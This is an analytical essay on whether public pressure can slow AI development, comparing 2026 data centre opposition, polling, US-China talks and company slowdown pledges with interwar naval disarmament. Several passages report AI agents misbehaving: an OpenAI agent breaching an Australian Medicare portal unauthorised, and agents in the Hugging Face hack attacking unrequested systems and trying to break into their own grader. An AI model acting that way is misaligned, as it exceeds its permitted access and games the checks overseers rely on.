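Some researchers think that complaints about water and electricity are partly objections to AI. The best evidence comes from comparing data centres with other buildings or with each other.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) summarises an experiment in which the institute compared reactions to data centres, distribution warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people judged the other three on their merits, but used a proposed data centre to judge the AI industry as a whole.

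In August, the polling company Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) asked 2,007 adults about data centres built for different purposes. ITIF is a think tank that wants more data centres built, and this Public First is not the super PAC network of the same name. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 42 per cent supported building more data centres in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 24 per cent opposed it. For data centres that train AI models, support fell to 31 per cent and opposition rose to 33 per cent. Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, says developers are on the front line of "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI".

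Views of AI probably aren't the whole reason people prefer a data center for online banking to one for AI training, though it would be very good news for campaigners if they were. People may believe that AI training uses more water and power, in which case they could prefer the banking site whatever they think of AI. Public First's own slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), report that people concentrated on resources and costs when they had to choose between considerations.

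The two sets of findings are consistent if people weigh the trouble a building causes them against what they think it is for. They put up with lorries from a warehouse because they want the parcels. Someone who expects AI to take their job or ruin their children's education has no such reason to put up with a higher electricity bill. Distrust of AI would then make the local complaints stronger without appearing among the reasons people give. This also helps explain why data centres are less popular than nuclear plants, even though most people presumably fear a nuclear accident more.

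### Can a building permit slow down a model?

Blocking a data centre could slow AI development, whatever the voters intended. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) points out that the largest proposed data centres are meant for training and running AI models, so limits on construction could substantially affect AI capacity. The National Security Institute reports that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. That is about a quarter of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together invested in 2025, though the spending would have been spread over several years and some projects have only been delayed.

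Suppose a company plans to open four equal sites next year and voters refuse one. If finding and connecting a replacement takes another eighteen months, the company has three-quarters of its planned new computing power during that time and all of it afterwards. It could also protect its training runs by giving users less computing power. The voters would have delayed the company, perhaps only slightly. To limit computing power permanently, communities in every state with enough electricity would have to refuse sites faster than companies could find others.

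Companies can also look abroad for data centre sites. Public First's slides describe the strength of opposition to data centres as "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". State moratoriums in Georgia, Ohio and Texas would cause developers much more trouble than town bans, because they could not simply move to the next county. The three governors had been elected on promises of moratoriums but had not yet taken office.

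The comparison with battleships also fails because the 1922 treaty limited the weapon itself, while a data centre ban is more like a ban on shipyards. A shipyard ban would have stopped passenger liners as well as warships and left the existing fleet at sea. Similarly, a ban on data centres stops those used for banking and video as well as AI, and it does nothing about the models already running.

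Even so, the data centre revolt has helped campaigners in a way that polls could not. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Mansoor that voters now had a tangible way to fight back. Anxious voters can do nothing about a training run, but they can attend a council meeting and vote against a data centre where one might take place. PauseAI and its allies still have to persuade those voters to care about what the data centre is for.

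### Could incidents do what the war did?

The war made people fear armaments without anyone having to explain the danger. Some supporters of AI restraint hope that accidents and misbehaviour by AI systems will make people fear AI in the same way. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI model that acts on computers by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

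The breach was a good story for campaigners because it involved a named company, a service Australians know and an AI model doing something nobody had authorised. But people couldn't see it happen, and for about three months they didn't know there was anything to worry about. When they did hear about it, they also heard that it had done little harm.

The proper way to measure its effect would be to ask Australians the same question shortly before and shortly after September. American polls are a much rougher test, because Americans heard other alarming news about AI that month. Quinnipiac's figures for expected harm, at least, did not rise.

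Another series of polls covers data centres. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes four surveys by the climate news outlet Heatmap that all used the same wording. The other polls below worded the question differently.

| Date | Poll | Opposed to a data centre nearby | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Heatmap | 42% | NationofChange |
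| February 2026 | Heatmap | 51% | NationofChange |
| March 2026 | Gallup | 71% | Gallup |
| June 2026 | University of Virginia | 65% | National Security Institute |
| August 2026 | Heatmap | About 75% | NationofChange |
| August 2026 | University of Massachusetts | 65% | Barrett |
| August 2026 | Public First | 46% | ITIF |
| October 2026 (published) | CNBC | 63% | Political Wire |

The three August polls differ by almost thirty points, so a small difference between two pollsters' figures isn't evidence that opinion changed. Public First's figure is low partly because 28 per cent of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. But Heatmap's own figures rose by about 33 points in a year, before the September news, and Gallup's 71 per cent predates the hack of Hugging Face in July. The incidents therefore can't have caused most of the increase, and CNBC's figure doesn't suggest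 that they added to it afterwards.

Two Bowling Green State University polls allow a before-and-after comparison in Ohio, though an uncertain one. The first found 78 per cent in favour of a temporary ban in the first ten days of September. Trapnell gives 71 per cent for the second, in October. If that figure is from the October poll, support fell slightly during the month when the alarming stories appeared. Campaign advertising could have caused the fall, or Ohioans may not connect a hacked health portal in Australia with a building site near Columbus.

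Gallup's comparison with nuclear power suggests that visible local harms can provoke more public opposition than disasters. Since Gallup began asking in 2001, opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 per cent, even after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Opposition to local data centres has passed that level without an accident.

A worse incident could still have a larger effect. The British came to dread bombing between the wars, although German air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, a tiny fraction of the war's dead. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin warned the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". More than four-fifths of those who later completed the Peace Ballot wanted all countries to abolish military aircraft. People who remembered the raids could imagine far worse ones. An AI incident that killed people, or cut off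 their wages or hospital treatment, might similarly help the public imagine something worse. The Medicare breach did not, because hardly anyone felt its effects.

The British government's response to the fear of bombers is less encouraging for supporters of restraint. In July 1934, while the disarmament talks were failing, it announced a large expansion of the Royal Air Force. A government frightened by hostile or uncontrolled AI agents could similarly decide that it needs better AI to defend against them.

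## Does public pressure restrain only the freer side in a race?

Britons and Americans who wanted smaller navies could march, sign petitions and vote against their representatives. Germans could do none of this after Hitler took power in 1933, and Mussolini had already ended it in Italy. By the early 1930s, Japanese politicians who supported naval limits risked their lives. Critics conclude that the peace movements restrained only the countries that tolerated them, and left those countries weaker when war came.

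The objection is easy to apply to AI. A successful American campaign would slow American companies, but the Chinese government would not allow a similar campaign at home. Chinese companies could then take the lead, and the campaign for safer AI would have given an advantage to a government its supporters cannot vote out.

### Fulham and Baldwin's "confession"

In *Beyond Appeasement* (1999), Lynch challenges what had become the standard history, in which the movements were ineffective and yet severely weakened resistance to Nazi Germany. Both claims could be true only if the campaigners failed to keep the peace but succeeded in holding down weapons budgets. So whether the movements weakened resistance depends on what delayed rearmament.

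The usual British evidence is a by-election in East Fulham, London, on 25 October 1933, eleven days after Germany walked out of the disarmament conference. Labour won a seat that the Conservatives had held by 14,521 votes, based on the earlier result given in the Evening Post's *Labour Victory* (1933). Conservative leaders took this as a vote against rearmament. On 12 November 1936 Baldwin seemed to admit that it had frightened him. He told the House of Commons "with an appalling frankness" that "this pacific democracy" would not have rallied to a call to rearm, and that he could imagine no surer way to lose an election.

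The Fulham by-election is weak evidence of what voters thought about defence. One Liberal newspaper called peace the main issue but also wrote that the constituency had "voted for better houses, not bigger battleships". A reader's letter in The Spectator's *The Fulham story* (1986) points out that the Conservative candidate was a controversial landlord, and that the government suffered big swings in other by-elections too. The Conservatives had won the seat in the 1931 landslide, so Labour would probably have recovered some votes there whatever Germany did.

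Baldwin's speech is better evidence, but it shows less than his critics thought. *Baldwin's Reputation* (Williamson, 2004) shows that Baldwin was talking about 1933 and 1934, and that he went on to say he had won a large majority for rearmament in 1935. In 1938 Winston Churchill published a shortened version of the speech that hid this. To make his account consistent, Churchill also removed his own remark that Baldwin had "fought, and largely won" the 1935 election on rearmament.

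The government announced a larger air force nine months after the Fulham by-election. It published the case for general rearmament in March 1935 and bigger programmes in 1936 and 1937. The New York Review of Books has repeated the older charge that Baldwin rejected anything more than a token increase in military spending, which is hard to reconcile with those programmes. Williamson accepts that their speed and scale are still open to debate. If Baldwin is to be believed, fear of the voters delayed British rearmament by perhaps a year.

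Money and strategy also slowed rearmament. Neville Chamberlain, as finance minister, set the limits and priorities for arms spending in 1934 and 1935. According to *British Rearmament in the 1930s* (1975), the government let the navy speed up its programme in 1936, but only as far as industry could manage without disrupting civilian work. Ministers hoped a large enough air force would deter Germany, and that year they planned to add only four battalions to the army. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* says they were choosing between conflicting recommendations from the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the armed forces. It also notes that the Battle of Britain was won with aircraft Chamberlain's government had ordered.

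Campaigners sometimes wanted a firmer policy than ministers did. Most people who completed the Peace Ballot accepted military action against an aggressor. In December 1935, soon after Italy invaded Abyssinia, news leaked that the foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, had agreed to offer Italy much of the country. A public outcry, in which supporters of the League of Nations were prominent, forced him to resign.

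### The ships America didn't build

The case against the movements is stronger in the United States. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022) argues that the Washington Treaty discouraged Congress from building even the ships the treaty allowed. Some members expected the next agreement to limit or scrap any new ships, wasting the money spent on them. Others feared starting an arms race. The paper quotes a historian who thinks this restraint "may have tempted" Japan's navy into an unrestricted race. Costlow wrote for the same defence think tank as Dodge and Hochberg, who attack AI arms control.

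His best evidence is a Japanese government document from September 1941, three months before Pearl Harbor. It predicted that the US Navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Had America started building sooner, Japan might never have had the chance to attack while its navy was stronger. But it might also have attacked sooner, since American rearmament was what alarmed its planners.

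Costlow also argues that arms control usually confirms decisions governments have already made for their own reasons, which weakens the charge. If he is right, Congress would have built few ships in the 1920s even without a treaty, and the treaty at least held Japan's capital ships to three-fifths of the American tonnage. The charge fits the campaigners better, because in 1928 they probably helped to shrink the American cruiser programme while Japan was building cruisers.

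America caught up, but late. Congress authorised building up to the treaty limits in 1934, and in 1940 it voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70 per cent. A country with large shipyards could recover from a late start, though with terrible losses in the first months of the war. It is much less certain that a country could recover from a late start in AI, because if AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might keep growing.

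### How Japan turned against limits

Japan had a parliament, competing parties and a lively press when it signed the Washington Treaty. Katō Tomosaburō, who had accepted the 60 per cent ratio, became prime minister in 1922 and carried out the cuts. He did so for strategic reasons rather than out of a belief in disarmament. Costlow quotes him telling colleagues that since Japan was much the weaker power, "it will be to our advantage to keep them tied down". Admiral Katō Kanji, no relation, wept the day Japan accepted the ratio and shouted that war with America started now.

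Supporters of limits were still winning in Japan in 1930. Hamaguchi Osachi's party, which wanted lower spending and good relations with Britain and America, took 273 of the 466 seats in the February election. His government then signed the London treaty, which gave Japan 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers.

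Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, argued that the government had no right to overrule him. The constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the armed forces, and the naval staff claimed to answer to the emperor alone. The opposition party took up this argument in parliament to embarrass Hamaguchi. Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified in October, and six weeks later a nationalist shot him at Tokyo station. He died of the wound the next year.

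The opposition leader who had attacked him, Inukai Tsuyoshi, became prime minister in December 1931. Young naval officers murdered him the following May. (Costlow dates the murder of a prime minister to 1936, but the army rebels who tried to kill a different prime minister that year failed.) No party leader headed a government again until after the war. At the officers' trial, large numbers of ordinary people petitioned for leniency, and the court gave light sentences. The navy minister then forced the admirals who had supported the treaties to retire, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty.

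Japanese voters had some influence at first, and a government they elected chose naval limits, so Japan was not a closed dictatorship that had tricked two democracies. Violence ended that influence, but much of the public had also turned against the limits, especially after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. British and American campaigners had no way to help the Japanese politicians who agreed with them, and the naval ratio the campaigners regarded as a success was the Japanese nationalists' best grievance.

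### What would restrain China?

China today is far less open than Japan was in 1930, and its people seem to worry less about AI than Americans do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample came from an online panel, whose members tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes. Both are reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they probably don't explain the 44-point gap. The question was about products, however, so the answers are weak evidence of what Chinese people would think of a joint pause.

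People in China who did want a pause would struggle to organise for one. The Communist Party allows no opposition parties or competitive national elections, and demonstrations need police permission. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. They would presumably remove posts organising a Chinese equivalent of PauseAI.

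Discontent can still change policy in China. In 2007 residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities moved it elsewhere. In late 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns spread across several cities, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions, though the spread of the virus and the cost of the lockdowns were also strong reasons to do so. In both cases people were objecting to something that directly affected them, as American opponents of data centres do.

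China's government has its own reasons for caution about AI. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it sees AI as a risk to the party's security as well as to international security. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that China's spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens party rule. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public. But a party worried about what chatbots tell its citizens may simply want obedient models, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

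If Xi Jinping decided on a pause, he could impose it faster than an American president could. In 2020, Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. Chinese AI companies could not fund a super PAC to fight a pause, as American companies can. Restraint is less likely to start in China without public pressure, but it would be easier to carry out because it would face no organised opposition.

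How much the United States would lose by holding back alone depends on the size of its lead. Mahmood, a newspaper columnist who gives no sources for his figures, puts American laboratories six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and China's own output of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of America's. Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead falls within his range. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month American pause would use up between half and all of that lead. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too, but few politicians would want to rely on that. A halt lasting years would need China's agreement.

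### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments were talking about AI before 2026. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). It would be the first under Trump's administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Former American officials argued that such talks would benefit the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

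Xi came to Washington in late September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Later that night, the White House published a list of outcomes with two items on AI: a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that nobody explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

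The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI. This mismatch suggests the two governments were some way from agreeing on how to define a training run.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most practical idea from the talks, and it would help even if neither side slowed down.

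Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should be involved in any major military action, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how this would work. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed global rules on AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two sides had planned a session of their new dialogue for November, but neither Xiong's account nor Bessent's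 remarks mention one.

These agreements do not limit what either country may build. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, and notes that they include no enforcement or verification. The naval powers went from an invitation to a treaty that listed ships by name in about six months. Trump and Xi had held three meetings in about the same time without publicly discussing a numerical limit. They were due to meet again in Miami in December.

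### Ways to avoid restraining one side

Campaigners can answer the objection by asking only for limits that bind every rival, as Borah did in 1921. The London treaty of 1930 added an escape clause. If a country not bound by its limits built ships that threatened one of the three main powers, that power could exceed its own limits, and the other two could exceed theirs in proportion.

Congress could similarly pass a pause that would begin only when China accepted an equivalent one and end if China broke its own. Such a law could not give China the lead as long as American inspectors could detect a breach quickly. But it would give Beijing a veto over American safety policy, and campaigners might spend years getting it passed and then see no effect.

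Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development unless both countries agree to slow down. Chips are the obvious means, because much of China's computing power comes from American chips. This resembles Hughes's position in 1921, when Japan's admirals gave up their demand for a 70 per cent ratio because, in their words, "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically".

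Japan left the naval treaty over permanent second place, which supports Goldstein and Salib on that point. The naval history gives less reason to expect threats to work. Chinese commentators expect tighter controls to push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent himself reported that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips that American rules still allow, because it is trying to build its own. A threat to cut off chips becomes weaker as Chinese factories catch up.

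Mahmood writes that some American policymakers want to extend their lead by up to two years before negotiating. That might improve the terms, but it would require, at least for a time, the race that campaigners want to prevent. Mahmood also writes that no two states of unequal strength have ever agreed to limit a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or constrained the other's development. The Washington Treaty, which did both, is a fair counterexample.

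An equal cap on computing power would be more acceptable to Beijing than a ratio, but it would restrain America much more at first. A country with 4 per cent of its rival's chip output would reach the cap later, if at all. American companies would surely make this argument to Congress, much as the General Board resisted deep cuts in 1921.

### Checking a ship and checking a training run

Each side would also have to know whether the other was complying. The naval powers did without inspectors because a battleship took about three years to build, could be built in only a few yards, and was hard to hide once finished. Outsiders could still get the details wrong. After the limits lapsed, Japan built the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever, behind screens. American intelligence knew that Japan was building battleships but underestimated the *Yamato*'s size and guns for most of the war.

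A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. Small training runs may not even need a recognisable data centre. Scher and his co-authors propose capping runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If an Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 320 of them could finish a run of that size in 90 days. They would fit into forty servers and use less than half a megawatt. A run a thousand times larger would need about 320,000 of these chips and several hundred megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore watch the largest runs far more easily than they could enforce a low cap.

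*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement of the easier kind. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and some chips could use cryptography to prove how much work they had done without revealing the training method. A joint body would compare these records with an inventory of chips and ask for access if they didn't match. The agreement would warn each country of what the other was building, but it would not stop either from building it.

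Daley mainly worries that better checks reveal more secrets. An inspector who sees enough to be sure no forbidden training run took place may also learn how the permitted ones work, and better AI would help the inspector's government extract more from the same records. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

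Neither kind of agreement is possible unless both governments want one. Daley thinks a shared interest in early warning is plausible while both sides expect their leads to be temporary. A government that expected AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage would have no reason to let its rival watch.

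## Has public pressure restrained AI development so far?

By 5 December 2026, no American law limited the capability of the AI models that companies could train. But three states had passed safety laws, OpenAI had shelved a model shortly before its planned release, and the heads of four leading AI companies had said publicly that progress should slow down. It is hard to say how much credit campaigners deserve, because public anger, alarming incidents, warnings from insiders and the companies' own interests all became pressing within a few months.

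### 2023 to 2025

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few weeks later that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI went on extending GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models.

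Little that Washington did in those years lasted. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports little follow-up. The European Union did pass binding rules, but the European Commission had proposed them in 2021, before ChatGPT or PauseAI existed, so the campaigners can't take credit for starting them.

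### The state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a very expensive model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Actors, unions and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of the state's Democratic members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that drew on advice from experts he had appointed and did not include the prohibition.

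Much the same happened in New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also prohibited releasing dangerous models. That December, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed it only after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

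| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

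None of these laws halts development or caps what a model can do, and each company writes its own safety framework. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small compared with the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a company under the law.

There is little evidence that constituents influenced these votes. Advocacy groups, AI researchers and the companies made most of the public arguments. The parents' letter is the clearest case of ordinary people making a specific request, and Hochul did not grant it. Voters may have had more influence on the legislatures, since both first passed stronger versions of the bills. After the industry lobbied against the bills, the governors weakened or vetoed them.

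Public pressure probably did more to protect the states' right to pass AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Governors, state attorneys general, children's groups and musicians objected, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Like the peace groups of 1928, these opponents only had to persuade Congress to reject a proposal.

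Supporters of national rules have since asked for less. In June 2026, a draft by a Republican and a Democrat would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the leading federal bills would override stronger state laws. The worst AI incidents cannot explain the 99 to 1 vote, which came a year before them. The incidents may well explain the change between June and December, and the midterm elections may too.

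### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of rival companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Berkowitz (2026) gives the order of events in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

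Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He thought that some of this would need government support, because it was legally difficult for competitors to do alone.
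3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that, for the third step, Amodei thought the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected joint testing of models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI to be harder still. He chose the Cold War's missile caps as a precedent, not the naval treaties.

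He hoped pacing would gain an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. This differed from what PauseAI wants, because pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allowed.

### Why then?

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other reason was the Hugging Face hack in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

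Amodei's account leaves out the public, but his timing suggests that public pressure mattered. He had known about the hack for weeks, but the essay appeared only days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, news coverage surged and members of Congress began demanding action. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thinks that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation. The plan was so detailed that Amodei had probably started work on it earlier. The outcry explains the essay less well than it explains why three competitors endorsed it the day it appeared, before anyone had settled what "slow" would mean.

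There is clearer evidence that pressure from employees had an effect. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The industry needed these employees and could not easily replace them. Amodei used the letter's title for his plan and linked to the letter.

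In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, lists the Hugging Face hack, new evidence that people were trying to misuse AI for biological weapons, and a gradual rise in concern as more people used and talked about AI. Martin treats this rise in concern as part of the cause, but it is the hardest of the three to test because polls showed little change in opinion that month.

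Critics saw commercial motives. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

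The commercial explanation is only partly convincing, because shares in AI companies fell after the announcements and Altman postponed OpenAI's share offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Still, a company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. Berkowitz more persuasively suggests that a voluntary slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. With the midterms 51 days away, legislators had realised they could win votes by attacking AI. On this account, public pressure made slowing down serve the companies' own interests, much as Harding had reason to get ahead of Borah.

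### What the companies did next

The promise about evaluators has gone furthest. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees', according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow cuts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which OpenAI can ask to delay publication. The evaluators can tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its promises, but they can't order it to stop development.

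OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best example of actual restraint since 2023. It lasted about seven weeks, until OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

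Public pressure probably wasn't the main reason for the delay. OpenAI had already said in August, before Coxon resigned, that it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. But the outcry may have made it riskier for the company to release a model that had failed a test. On 29 September, while Altman was presenting new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, and a second scandal of that kind would have been very damaging.

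Other releases went ahead. The products Altman presented that day included a personal assistant meant to act more independently. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and completed its share offering. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the schedule the company would otherwise have kept, which only OpenAI knows.

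Anthropic's lobbying also looked less bold than its chief executive's essay. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He thinks the company's business interests had won.

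In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for more the following month. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, to set a speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and to make broader rules on pace. Safety advocates had widely criticised the leaked draft, so they may have influenced the change. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, since the case for pacing over pausing depends on that optimism.

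### Trump and Congress

Members of Congress were working on AI safety legislation before the companies spoke. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The night the essay came out, Senate Republican leader John Thune called Democrat Amy Klobuchar to discuss legislation they were working on. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until members had passed safeguards.

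Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but neither chamber of Congress passed any of them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never acted until it had "a holy heck moment".

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would have created a board with power to set safety standards and required companies to hand over new models for inspection 45 days before release. Ted Cruz blocked it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected to giving the board so much authority and wanted federal standards to deal with the differing state laws as well.

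Trump signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia while hosting the heads of the AI companies at the White House. Two weeks earlier he had called fears about AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit it a "conspiracy". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a promise by the industry to police itself, with internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentioned possible future laws only vaguely, and Amodei told reporters that it was just "a start".

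Trump went somewhat further in October, when he set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

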